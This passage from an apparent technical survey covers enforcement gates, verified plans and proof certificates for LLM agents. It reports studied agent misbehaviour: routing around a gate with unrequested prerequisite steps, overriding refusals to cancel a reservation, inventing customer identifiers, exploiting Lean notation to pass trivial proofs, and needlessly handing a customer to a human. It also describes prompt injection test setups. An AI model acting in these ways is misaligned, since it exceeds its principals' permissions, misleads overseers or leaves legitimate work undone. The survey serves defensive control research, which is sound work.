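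To test this, Khan wrote a careless Python program in which agents share a counter without a lock. It exceeded the limit in all 30 runs. Three careful versions, including a Python counter with a lock, stayed within the limit in every run. The Rust library is therefore no better at keeping to a budget than a correct program in another language, but it makes this error hard to commit. The protection works only within a single program, so it can't help agents that run on different machines. None of the 21 projects uses Rust.

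Another comparison put an agent into a retry loop with a budget of two cents. With each of five existing controls, the agent exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Three controls limit the number of steps instead of the cost, and the other two add up the cost only after each call. With Khan's library, the agent never exceeded the budget. Khan notes that the runs were nearly identical, so they are much weaker evidence than 30 independent trials. A four-line Python counter with the same cost estimate also prevented overruns with a single agent, which suggests that the benefit comes from reserving money before the call. In a separate test, the library, a locked Python counter and Ye and Tan's framework all kept to a two-cent budget. When Khan lowered the budget to about half a cent, less than the reservation for one call, the library stayed within it by refusing to start.

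To measure how resource limits affect agents' work, Ye and Tan had a coding agent and a reviewing agent try to solve 70 programming problems, once with limits and once without a token budget. The limits cut average consumption by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, while the number of solved problems fell from 42 to 37, a difference that could be due to chance. The token budget was 50,000, well above the average in either condition, so it probably stopped few runs. The agents with limits also had at most three rounds instead of six and could see how many tokens they had used. Most of the savings probably came from these two measures and from avoiding a few runaway runs, which made consumption without the budget extremely uneven.

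### Limits that hold with a certain probability

Sometimes a worst-case bound exists but is too high to be useful. At the token prices above, a call with 20,000 input tokens costs between $0.08 and $0.16, depending on the length of the answer, so the worst case for a task of 100 such calls is $16.00. If past calls cost $0.10 on average, the expected total is $10.00.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the total of many independent costs is likely to rise above its expected value:

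P(total ≥ expected total + t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (n × w²))

Here n is the number of calls and w is the difference between the highest and lowest cost of a call, which is $0.08. For 100 calls, the right side is 0.01 when t is about $1.21. A budget of $11.22 is therefore enough with a probability of at least 0.99, and is $4.78 lower than the budget that would always be enough.

"Within budget with probability 0.99" is a much weaker claim than "within budget". It allows one task in a hundred to go over, and if the company runs 100 independent tasks a day, the chance of at least one overrun can be as high as 63%. The claim also assumes that the average is right and the costs are independent. Costs in a retry loop aren't independent, because one failure makes the next more likely. An attacker can also choose inputs that lead to long answers, which makes the past average of $0.10 a poor predictor of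 cost.

Talluri and colleagues assume in their proof that every tool call uses a fixed, known amount of the budget. If the amounts are random, they write, the proof guarantees only that expected use stays within the budget, and a budget that is sufficient on average may still be too small in half of all cases. If the amount each call uses is bounded, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives a limit on total use that holds with high probability. The amounts don't have to be independent, but the expected amount for each call, given everything that happened before it, must have a known upper bound.

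A gate could also reserve, for each call, an amount that 99% of past calls stayed below. The solver would still check the arithmetic, but the proof would depend on a statistical estimate. Over ten calls, the probability that at least one exceeds its reservation can be as high as 10%. To keep that probability to at most 1%, the gate would need to reserve an amount that 99.9% of calls stay below, which takes thousands of past calls to estimate well.

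A company can use both kinds of limit for the same task. Before the task starts, it can estimate from the distribution of costs whether $11.22 is likely to be enough. During the task, the gate admits each call only if its worst-case cost fits within the remaining budget, so an unusually expensive task stops unfinished instead of exceeding the budget.

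## Checking a whole plan before it starts

A gate that checks calls one at a time can keep the purchasing agent within its $5,000 budget and still leave the company worse off. Suppose the $900 order is for desk frames and the $850 order is for the tops that fit them. The gate admits the frames, and the card company charges the full 3% fee. The gate then refuses the tops because the total could exceed the budget, leaving the company with frames it can't use. If the gate had checked both orders together, the agent could have reduced the second one before buying anything.

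An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying a different sequence of steps. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) ran an agent through 50 simulated procurement projects behind a gate that refused any step whose prerequisites were unfinished. When the user asked for such a step, the model Qwen3.6-35B sometimes completed the missing prerequisites, which nobody had requested, and then carried out the step. The gate allowed every call because its prerequisites were finished by the time it arrived. All 36 premature or unrequested steps happened this way, and they disappeared when the gate also refused steps the user hadn't asked for.

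### The verifier tax

In one study, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, even when a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax and consider it the most significant result in the literature on enforcement. They add that it rests on this study alone and needs independent replication.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. Each model worked under three arrangements. In the first, nothing checked its tool calls. In the second, the same model also acted as planner and verifier, and the verifier could reject a call and make the agent try again. The third added the policy's rules to the verifier's prompt. After three rejections in one turn, the final proposal went through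 anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs. Each model attempted every task three times under each arrangement, for a total of 2,970 runs.

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier with policy | Completed without a violation, no verifier | Completed without a violation, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
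| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The table shows that agents completed almost no tasks safely even when nothing blocked them. It therefore doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' explanation that the low figures come from agents finding other unsafe routes after a block. Rejections reduced task success only slightly. Runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither.

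The 94% also covers only one model, GPT-OSS-20B, and only the forbidden calls it made on the retail tasks. This model made up customer or order identifiers in 93.7% of its retail runs. In one run, the customer didn't want to share identifying details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted these made-up details. The verifier could hardly have prevented this, since it was prompted to approve every search for a customer. The 94% therefore seems to exclude these searches.

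The verifier clearly added computation. The arrangements with a planner and a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent, though the planner used some of those tokens. Sah and colleagues used a language model as the verifier, so their results are weak evidence about solvers. The results show that a verifier can catch most of what it looks for while nearly every task still ends in a violation, if its rules have a large enough gap.

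### A plan written as a graph

Soteria, the system by He and colleagues, tries to prevent stranding by having the agent write its plan in a small programming language before it calls any tool. The plan is a graph of states, which are stages of the procedure, connected by arrows called transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call and can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent may take that transition. Every path ends in an accepting state, where the task is complete, or a halting state, where the agent can't safely continue.

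He and colleagues use the example of an airline customer who wants to cancel a reservation. In a simplified version of the policy, the agent must verify that no flight in the reservation has already flown, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The agent proposes this plan:

| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | get the reservation | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | compute the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
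| CHECK_RULES | none | DO_CANCEL if hours ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | cancel the reservation | DONE |

DONE is an accepting state and NOT_PERMITTED is a halting state. The plan looks sensible, but it never checks whether a flight has flown.

### What is known at each state

To prove anything about a plan, the verifier needs to know which values the variables can have at each point. Soteria describes them with a formula called the symbolic state, which covers every combination of values with which the plan could arrive there. Each transition extends the formula:

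known before AND guard AND what the tool guarantees

The last part comes from the tool's contract, which consists of a precondition that the inputs must satisfy and a postcondition that the result is guaranteed to satisfy. In the example, the formula at DO_CANCEL means that the reservation is the one the lookup returned, that "hours" is the time since booking, and that hours ≤ 24. The formula does not give "hours" a specific value, so one proof covers every booking.

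When several paths lead to the same state, Soteria joins their formulas with OR. Suppose a purchasing plan asks a manager for approval if the amount is above $1,000, stops if the manager refuses, and otherwise goes on to place the order. Smaller orders skip the approval. At the state that places the order, the verifier then has

(amount > 1000 AND approved) OR (amount ≤ 1000)

Both halves are compatible with R2, so the plan obeys that rule for every amount at once.

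### Three checks on the plan

Soteria first checks the tools' preconditions. At each call, the symbolic state and the guard together must imply the tool's precondition. For instance, if a payment tool accepts only positive amounts, a plan that could call it with an amount of zero fails the check.

It then checks that the plan can't get stuck. Each state must be reachable with some values, since otherwise the plan contains a branch that can never run. Every combination of values that can arrive must also satisfy at least one guard. The guards "hours ≤ 24" and "hours > 24" meet this condition. If the agent had written "hours < 24" for the first guard, a booking exactly 24 hours old would satisfy neither, and the solver could return that case as a counterexample.

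This check doesn't rule out the problem of the desk frames. A plan that buys the frames and then halts because the fee is too high never gets stuck, since halting is a permitted ending. To exclude such a plan, the company has to require in the plan's own contract that the agent place either both orders or neither. The contract in the airline example similarly requires that the reservation end up either cancelled or unchanged.

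The remaining check is compliance with the policy on every path, and here the cancellation plan fails.

### Turning the order of calls into a formula

A rule such as "check for flown flights before cancelling" concerns the history of the run, which the plan's variables don't contain. Soteria adds the history to the proof in the form of a step counter and a log for each tool that a rule mentions. A log entry contains the step number, the inputs and the result. These records exist only in the proof and have no effect when the plan runs. The rule becomes:

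For every entry in the cancellation log, the flown-check log has an entry with a smaller step number, the same reservation and the result "true".

The verifier tests this formula at every state where the plan can end. On the path to NOT_PERMITTED, the cancellation log is empty, so the formula is true. On the path to DONE, the cancellation log has one entry and the flown-check log has none, so the formula is false. Soteria rejects the plan and reports the failed rule to the planner.

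The planner can repair the plan by adding a state that calls the flown check. The call alone isn't enough, because its result could be "false", and the formula requires "true". The plan also needs a guard that sends the agent to DO_CANCEL only if no flight has flown. The successful path then produces these records:

| Step | Call | Known about the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | get the reservation | matches the requested reservation |
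| 1 | check that no flight has flown | true |
| 2 | compute the hours since booking | at most 24 |
| 3 | cancel the reservation | cancelled |

The entry at step 1 now satisfies the formula for the cancellation at step 3. R2 has the same structure, with the manager's approval in place of the flown check.

He and colleagues hand these formulas to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that uses Z3. Dafny has ten seconds to check each state. If verification fails, the planner receives the error and can try again, up to eight times in the main experiments.

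#### Where a value came from

Some rules concern the source of a value. An airline may require that a refund amount come from the reservation, so that the agent can't make it up. To check this, Soteria keeps a third record, a map that lists for each variable the tools whose results went into its current value. If the plan computes the refund as the fare minus a fee, and the fare came from the reservation lookup, the refund's list includes that lookup. If the plan sets the refund to $500 directly, the list is empty and the plan violates the rule.

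The map tracks sources but doesn't check the calculation, so a plan that refunded twice the fare would pass this rule. The map also doesn't distinguish between two calls to the same tool, so a plan that looked up two reservations and refunded one of them at the other's price would pass too. A separate rule would have to compare the amounts.

#### Sub-plans

Writing a correct plan gets harder as tasks grow, so He et al. prepare a library of sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling or refunding, and verify each one in advance. For "cancel my reservation and refund me", the planner only has to connect two sub-plans and add a branch in case one halts.

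The verifier then treats a sub-plan like a tool. It checks that the sub-plan's precondition is true where the plan invokes it, then assumes the postcondition holds afterwards, without examining the steps inside. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, sub-plans reduced the median plan size from 11 states to 8, and 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without sub-plans.

The shortcut makes the contracts more important. If the purchasing company had a sub-plan for buying furniture, its contract would need to include the maximum the sub-plan can spend. Without that figure, the verifier couldn't prove R3 for a plan that uses the sub-plan twice.

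Plans also can't contain loops, so an agent can't plan to keep asking a supplier until it answers. For steps that need judgement, a plan can use a language model, for example to choose flights with enough seats. The proof assumes that the chosen flights have enough seats. Soteria checks this when the plan runs and halts if the model keeps failing.

### Why a verified plan still needs a gate

The language model that carries out the plan may not follow it. Soteria also lets some plans go ahead without a complete proof, because it uses the best partly verified plan it has when the planner runs out of attempts. Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one rule in 42% of 50 airline tasks when it had verified plans and sub-plans but no gate.

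Soteria therefore checks every call again at run time. It adds the proposed call to the execution trace and evaluates the rules on the result. All the values are known by then, so ordinary code can do this without a solver. After the call, Soteria compares the result with the tool's postcondition. If the result violates the postcondition, the run stops, because every proof about the plan relied on that postcondition.

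By default, the agent receives the plan as a flowchart, which shrinks as results come in, and it may make any call that breaks no rule, even if the call isn't in the plan. For example, if the customer also asks about another reservation, the agent can look it up. Soteria also has a strict mode, available only for fully verified plans, which would block that lookup because it isn't in the plan.

The flowchart is useful after a refusal. If the agent tries to cancel too early, the gate reports the rule and the missing flown check, and the flowchart shows which step follows that check. An agent behind an ordinary gate gets at most the reason for the refusal. Agent-C generates another call after a rejection, but it has no plan that shows what should follow the new call.

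A plan can help even when no gate has blocked an action. In one retail task, a customer wanted to exchange an item. Working without a plan or a gate, Claude Opus 4.6 made 11 lookups and then transferred the customer to a human, although it had everything it needed to make the exchange. With Soteria, the same model completed the exchange. Across the retail tasks that required a change, the model made the expected change in 57% of tasks without Soteria and in all of them with it.

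### Soteria on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench and on 43 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and programming jobs. They selected the Toolathlon tasks that involve terminals, files and documents. They compared Soteria with an agent without controls, a language model judge and two monitors that check rules call by call. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it and broke none of the formulas. Each cell gives the best result among these four alternatives, followed by Soteria's result.

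| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. With Soteria, agents followed the formulas in every task. With each of the alternatives, they did so in at most 93% of tasks on any benchmark.

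Like Agent-C's perfect score, this one shows only that the enforcement worked, because the gate and the count of violations use the same 98 formulas. People wrote or validated these formulas in a few hours per benchmark, then corrected some and added others while auditing the results. The formulas can still contain errors. For example, the policy grants $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the published formula accepts either amount in either case.

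It isn't clear what the airline's policy forbids. In one task, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class in order to cancel it, which He and colleagues describe as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But none of their 24 airline formulas forbids it, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the benchmark's reference solution for that task does the same thing. Zhang and colleagues also removed a rule from their own gate because some of the benchmark's reference solutions contradicted it. The rule, which Soteria's main example also uses, forbids cancelling partly flown reservations.

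If violations are ignored, Soteria still does well on the airline and retail tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of the retail tasks without controls and 90.4% with Soteria. On Toolathlon, it completed 30.2% without controls and 18.6% with Soteria. Many of the violations there were failures to look at a file before or after writing it. Whether the lower completion rate is acceptable depends on how much the company cares about such rules.

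To find out which parts of Soteria matter, He and colleagues tested it on the airline tasks, adding one part at a time. The table shows how often the agent succeeded without a violation.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 32% |
| Verified plan | 46% | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 50% | 38% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans and gate | 60% | 62% |

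One task is worth two points here, so verification by itself had no measurable effect on success. Most of the improvement came with the gate. The experiment didn't test the gate without a plan, so it doesn't show how much planning adds when an agent already has a good gate. The closest comparison is with AgentSpec, one of the call-by-call monitors, which He and colleagues ran with a translation of their formulas. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and at most three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

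Planning also affects cost. In the airline and retail conversations, Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer says something, and an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80 instead of $0.32. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### Gates without a plan

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a gate alone. They had a model turn the airline policy of τ²-bench into 16 rules. Ordinary code checked these rules against the database before each change. The agent, Qwen3-235B, attempted all 50 tasks twice under each of four conditions, with the same random seeds and the policy always in its prompt.

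| Condition | Tasks passed | Changes made in breach of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No further control | 39% | 26 |
| Tool results also show what the rules permit | 52% | 4 |
| A refusal that the agent can override by repeating the call | 49% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 0 |

The gate raised the pass rate by 15 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 26), so blocking helped this agent even without a plan to guide it afterwards. The three kinds of control had pass rates too close to rank, but only the gate stopped every violation. When the agent could override a refusal, it sometimes gave in to the customer, and once it cancelled a reservation "as a goodwill gesture".

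For the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the gate made no clear difference. The pass rate went from 73.0% to 75.5%, and the interval for the change ran from −4.5 to +10 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes the two models make. Without the gate, Qwen3-235B tried something the rules could catch in 24% of its runs, compared with 3.5% for Qwen3.6-35B. The smaller model's mistakes were mostly wrong flights, payments or passenger details in changes that the policy allowed. A plan verifier wouldn't catch those either, unless a formula specified the right flight.

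Other experiments on the airline tasks also found gains. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) put four handwritten gates in front of GPT-4o mini and ran each of the 50 tasks five times. The share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, according to *NOMOS*. The gate in *NOMOS* significantly raised the share of airline tasks that an agent completed in all of two, three or four attempts, but brought no such gain in retail.

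The airline tasks favour blocking because in nearly half of them the agent should refuse and change nothing. In those tasks, a block produces the right outcome, and the agent only has to explain it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the agent tried to cancel a reservation that didn't qualify. The gate blocked the cancellation and returned the reason, the agent explained it to the customer, and the task passed.

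The same feature can make a gate that blocks too much look better than it is. When *NOMOS* put its gate in front of Llama-3.3-70B, state-changing calls in the airline runs dropped from 413 to 28, and task success still rose. On tasks that require a change, a bad gate does harm, as the guard code without access to the dialogue did in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

Planning ahead should help in cases like one from Zhang and colleagues, in which a customer wanted different flights on a basic economy ticket. The policy doesn't allow that change, so the reference solution upgrades the ticket first and then changes the flights. The agent tried to change the flights first, and the gate correctly refused. A planner that had to produce a plan satisfying the rule before the first call could have put the upgrade first.

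These results conflict less than they seem to. Blocking helps when an agent often attempts forbidden changes and the right response is to do nothing. It makes little difference when the agent rarely attempts them, or when it fails for other reasons, as the small models in the verifier tax study mostly did. It hurts when the gate refuses legitimate calls.

To test this account, researchers could run the same models on the same tasks with no control, with a gate, with a verified plan, and with both, repeating each task several times under each condition. They should report tasks that call for a refusal separately from tasks that call for a change, and people who didn't write the enforced formulas should judge the violations. If plans mainly help agents recover after the gate blocks an action, adding a plan to the gate should help most on tasks that call for a change and in runs with a block.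 If the gain is just as large in runs without a block, the plan is working as instructions, and an unverified plan behind the same gate might do nearly as well.

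## Proofs and solver traces that others can replay

Each approval, whether of a single call or a whole plan, depends on an answer from a solver or another program. If an auditor asks six months later why the agent could place the $900 order, and the log contains only "unsat", the auditor has to trust the solver and whoever ran it. A solver can record better evidence, some of which the auditor can check without a solver.

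### What a solver can leave behind

A solver trace is the record of a solver run. It contains the query, the solver's version and settings, the verdict, and any supporting evidence. How much an outsider can do with the trace depends on that evidence.

| Output | In the purchasing example | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | "unsat" for the $900 order | run the query again |
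| Counterexample | fee = 0.03 for the $1,760 order | put the value into the formulas and calculate |
| Unsatisfiable core | "fee ≤ 0.03" and the negated R3, for the $900 order | see which facts the approval depended on |
| Certificate | a list of multipliers for the $900 order | check the proof without a solver |

Anyone with a calculator can check a counterexample, such as a 3% fee that takes the $1,760 order over the budget. When a gate negates the rule, however, the agent is allowed to spend money if the answer is "unsat". That answer is harder to check because it covers every possible fee, so no single example can confirm it.

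The unsatisfiable core for the $900 order doesn't include "fee ≥ 0", so the approval would still be correct if the card company started paying rebates. It does include "fee ≤ 0.03", so a rise in the maximum fee would require a new check. The core only lists formulas that contradict one another, and someone still has to prove that they do.

### A certificate for the $900 order

The query for this order contains three inequalities:

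fee ≥ 0

fee ≤ 0.03

3200 + 900 × (1 + fee) > 5000

The last inequality simplifies to 900 × fee > 900. Multiplying "fee ≤ 0.03" by 900 gives 900 × fee ≤ 27. No number is both at most 27 and above 900, so no fee within that limit can exceed the budget.

To let a program check this argument, we move all terms of each inequality to the left side, multiply each inequality by a nonnegative number, and add the results.

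| Inequality | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fee ≥ 0 | 0 | 0 ≥ 0 |
| 0.03 − fee ≥ 0 | 900 | 27 − 900 × fee ≥ 0 |
| 900 × fee − 900 > 0 | 1 | 900 × fee − 900 > 0 |
| Sum | | −873 > 0 |

The fee cancels out and leaves a false statement, so the three inequalities can't all be true. The certificate consists of the multipliers 0, 900 and 1. With 800 in place of 900, the sum would be 100 × fee − 876 > 0. The fee would no longer cancel, so the checker would reject the certificate. The number 873 is the amount, in dollars, that remains of the budget if the company pays the highest fee.

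Farkas' lemma (1902) guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear inequalities over the real numbers have no common solution. Strict inequalities (">") need a slightly extended version. The certificate grows with the number of inequalities. For the plan to place orders of $900 and then $847, the multipliers are 900 and 847 for the two fee limits and 1 for the negated rule. The multiplied inequalities add up to −0.59 > 0, which is false, so this plan leaves at least 59 cents.

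Multipliers alone aren't always enough. If the company must spend exactly $7 on pens that cost $2 each, no multipliers can refute the equation 2 × pens = 7, because it has the solution 3.5. The certificate needs an extra step that uses the requirement that pens come in whole numbers. A certificate also needs separate parts when a query contains "or". If the gate checks R1, R2 and R3 in one query, the solver must rule out a violation of each rule, and the multipliers above cover only R3. A large query can have millions of such cases.

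### Running the solver again or checking a certificate

The auditor can replay a recorded check by running the solver again on the stored query. If the answer is the same, the company probably didn't make up the recorded verdict. However, a bug in the solver could produce the same wrong answer both times. The answer may also change for harmless reasons. For example, a slower computer can reach the time limit and return "unknown". The auditor therefore needs the exact solver version, settings and random seed.

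If the record contains a certificate, the auditor can check that instead. It doesn't matter how the solver found the multipliers, or whether the solver has bugs elsewhere. The auditor has to trust only the checker, which for the $900 order needs little more than multiplication and addition with exact fractions. Z3 and cvc5, by contrast, each have hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

Solver bugs are a real concern. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) merged pairs of formulas with known answers into new formulas whose answers they could work out in advance. Over four months, they found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, including 29 soundness bugs, in which the solver gives a wrong answer. The same researchers then used a simpler method, replacing operators in existing formulas, such as "≤" with "<", and comparing the solvers'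 answers. In a year, they found 819 confirmed bugs, including 184 soundness bugs.

The developers have since fixed most of these bugs, and many appeared only with unusual formulas that a purchasing gate would never produce. The query for the $900 order is very unlikely to trigger one. The risk is higher for rules about strings, because an attacker may be able to influence the text in a tool call's arguments. A wrong "unsat" is more dangerous than a wrong "sat" because it lets a forbidden order through, and without a certificate nobody may notice. A wrong "sat" blocks a legitimate order, but evaluating the counterexample exposes the mistake. Running a second solver helps unless both make the same mistake.

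### Proof formats and checkers

Solvers write certificates in several formats.

| Format | What it covers | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| DRAT | true-or-false formulas | the checker works out why each step follows |
| LRAT | true-or-false formulas | each step names the earlier steps it needs |
| Alethe | SMT formulas | Carcara, a checker written in Rust |
| Cooperating Proof Calculus | SMT formulas, from cvc5 | the Ethos checker |
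| Lean proof | any mathematical statement in Lean | Lean's kernel |

A DRAT proof lists the clauses that the solver derived. It leaves out why each clause follows, so checking can take as long as solving did. LRAT adds those reasons, which makes checkers simple enough that researchers have proved several of them correct.

Proofs in these formats can be enormous. In an extreme case from 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle a mathematical question about colouring whole numbers, and the proof took up 200 terabytes. The certificate for the $900 order, by contrast, fits on one line. Alethe's rule for linear arithmetic takes multipliers like the ones in that certificate as its arguments.

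SMT proofs are less mature than SAT proofs because they must cover many kinds of reasoning, such as string rules and arithmetic simplifications. Some proofs contain steps that the solver asserts without details. Carcara labels such a proof "holey" instead of "valid", and a gate that requires certificates should treat it as if no proof had been supplied.

Lean can also check solvers' proofs. Lean-SMT, a 2025 tool, has the solver cvc5 search for a proof and then rebuilds that proof in Lean. A bug in cvc5 can make the attempt fail, but it can't make Lean accept a false statement.

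A checker must also confirm that the certificate was produced for the query being checked. The multipliers for the $900 order prove nothing about a $9,000 order, even though the certificate's arithmetic is correct.

### Contracts that require a proof for every call

In the gates described so far, the company runs the check and the agent waits for the result. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, by Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent instead supplies a Lean proof with each tool call, and a program called the Airlock checks it. Only the Airlock can access the tools, and it performs the call only if the proof is correct.

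Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three conditions that must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most €2,000, including fees.
- Only the consulate receives the passport.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock also holds €300 for the agency and releases the money when the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted.

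For each call, the Airlock writes down the statement that the agent has to prove:

For every s and s′: s matches what the agent can see AND s satisfies the contract AND the call can lead from s to s′ IMPLIES s′ satisfies the contract

Here, s is a possible state before the call, and s′ is any state during or after it. The agent may not see the whole state, so the proof has to cover every state consistent with what it sees. The proof also has to cover every response the tool might give, including a failure halfway through. A description of each tool, agreed beforehand, lists the possible effects.

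The agent must also prove that this description allows at least one outcome. Otherwise, a call that the description doesn't cover would pass automatically, for the same reason that contradictory facts make a solver return "unsat" for any order.

Suppose the agent wants to book Hotel Aurora for €900 on the first night, with nothing spent so far and a recorded rating of 8. The proof has to show that 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000, that 8 ≥ 7, and that the booking sends the passport to nobody. Lean can do these steps by calculation, so the agent needs to write only one line. The example session continues like this:

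| Agent's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere for €260 | rejected, because the hotel has no rating |
| Rate Hotel Belvedere | 5 out of 10 |
| Rate it again | still 5, because the first rating stays on record |
| Rate Hotel Aurora | 8 out of 10 |
| Book Hotel Aurora for €900 | booked |
| Send the passport to an address from an email | rejected, because the address isn't the consulate's |
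| Collect the €300 while the visa is pending | rejected |
| Collect the €300 after the visa is granted | paid |

In this story, Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission and the email contains a planted instruction, but the Airlock detects neither. It rejects the calls because the statements are false and so have no correct proof. Ciliberto and colleagues wrote the session as an illustration, with schematic proofs, so it doesn't measure how well real agents would perform.

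The ratings come from a language model with a fixed prompt, since no formula defines a good hotel. The proof treats the recorded rating as a fact. A hotel that writes its description to get a high rating from the model could therefore be booked within the terms of the contract, even though the family later regrets the choice.

#### Who writes the statement

An agent that could choose its own statement could prove that 1 = 1 and attach the proof to any call. Comparing the statement's text doesn't prevent this, because Lean lets users define new notation, and an agent could redefine a symbol so that the same text means something trivial. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited notation changes in a system that accepted Lean proofs. The Airlock can avoid this by building the statement directly in the internal language of Lean's kernel, where the agent's notation has no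 effect.

The kernel could also have a bug. Since version 4.35, Lean has offered an option to run several checkers on the same proof. If the Airlock requires all of them to accept, a false statement gets through only if every checker wrongly accepts its proof.

#### Undecidable rules and the cost of finding proofs

When a solver returns "unknown", an ordinary gate has to refuse the call. The Airlock can still accept it if the agent finds a proof another way, for instance with a language model trained to write proofs. The contract can therefore contain rules that no solver decides in every case. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any gate that uses the same information and safely enforces the contract permits only calls for which the Airlock's statement is true. If the contract's statements are undecidable, a gate that always gives a definite answer must sometimes reject a call for which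 the statement is true.

This flexibility helps only if the agent can find the proofs. Otherwise, it stays within the contract but doesn't finish the trip. Ciliberto and colleagues leave practical evaluation to later work and list what it should measure, including the time to find and check proofs and the cost of completing a task. Until someone reports those figures, it's hard to tell whether the approach suits an agent that makes hundreds of calls. Their guarantee also applies to the state as the contract models it, so it protects the family only if the model matches the world.

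### Certificates with conditions before and after an action

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) also uses Lean to check agents' actions, but the agent doesn't write proofs. For each tool, people write one condition that must be true before the action and another that must be true afterwards. For example, a file might have to be in a certain folder, belong to the user and be more than 30 days old before it can be deleted. The agent proposes an action, and a small program outside the agent checks the first condition, performs the action and checks the second. A certificate for a whole run joins these steps and requires each to start in the state where the previous one ended.

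For a certificate to pass, Lean's kernel must accept it, and its printed list of assumptions must contain only Lean's three standard axioms and any others the developers have declared. The list reveals any use of "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Without this check, a program could fill every certificate with placeholders.

The paper's simplified definition has a weakness that the Airlock is designed to avoid. The conditions are part of the certificate, so a certificate whose conditions are always true would pass both tests. Whoever checks the certificate therefore also has to compare its conditions with the ones the company wrote.

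Koomullil tested the gate on an agent that manages files with nine tools. Koomullil originally planned to plant malicious instructions for the agent to read, but the model, GPT-5, refused to follow them more than 95% of the time. Koomullil instead inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's runs. The gate blocked 12 of them (67%), and a list of forbidden text patterns blocked 28%. Neither blocked any of six legitimate but destructive actions.

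Koomullil had set a target of 95% before the experiment, and the gate fell well short of it. Every certificate was correct, but the rules didn't prohibit six actions that the experimenter considered unsafe, so the gate let them through. Five were deletions within a limit of five, and the gate correctly blocked the sixth deletion. The other action moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files had no condition on age. Excluding the five permitted deletions, the gate blocked 12 of 13. The percentages are rough because there were so few cases.

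### What the record needs

A certificate for one query doesn't explain the whole decision. To replay the approval of the $900 order, the auditor needs several other items.

| Item | For the $900 order | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Specification version | the formulas for R1, R2 and R3 on that day | the rules may have changed since |
| Facts and their sources | $3,200 from the ledger, with the time of the lookup | to rebuild the query |
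| Tool call | place_order, with the supplier and the amount | to compare it with the call that ran |
| Query | the declarations and formulas sent to the solver | to find errors in how the gate built it |
| Solver settings | name, version, time limit and random seed | to run the solver again |
| Verdict and certificate | "unsat", with 0, 900 and 1 | to check the conclusion |
| Tool responses | the order confirmation and the later charge | to replay the steps that followed |
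| Hashes and signatures | one set for each entry | to detect later changes |

The auditor first rebuilds the query from the specification and the facts and compares it with the stored query. If the gate left out an earlier order or used an old version of R2, the two queries will differ. The auditor then checks the certificate and confirms that the agent placed the same order that the gate approved.

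A hash is a short value calculated from data so that changing the data almost certainly changes the value. Each log entry can include the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes the $3,200 in entry 40 to $2,200, the hash stored in entry 41 no longer matches. That person could recalculate every later hash, so the gate should also sign its entries with a key that nobody else has. Giving somebody else a copy of the latest hash to keep protects against replacement of the whole log.

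### Replaying an agent's run

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, describe a record of this kind for everything an agent does in a task. It has three parts:

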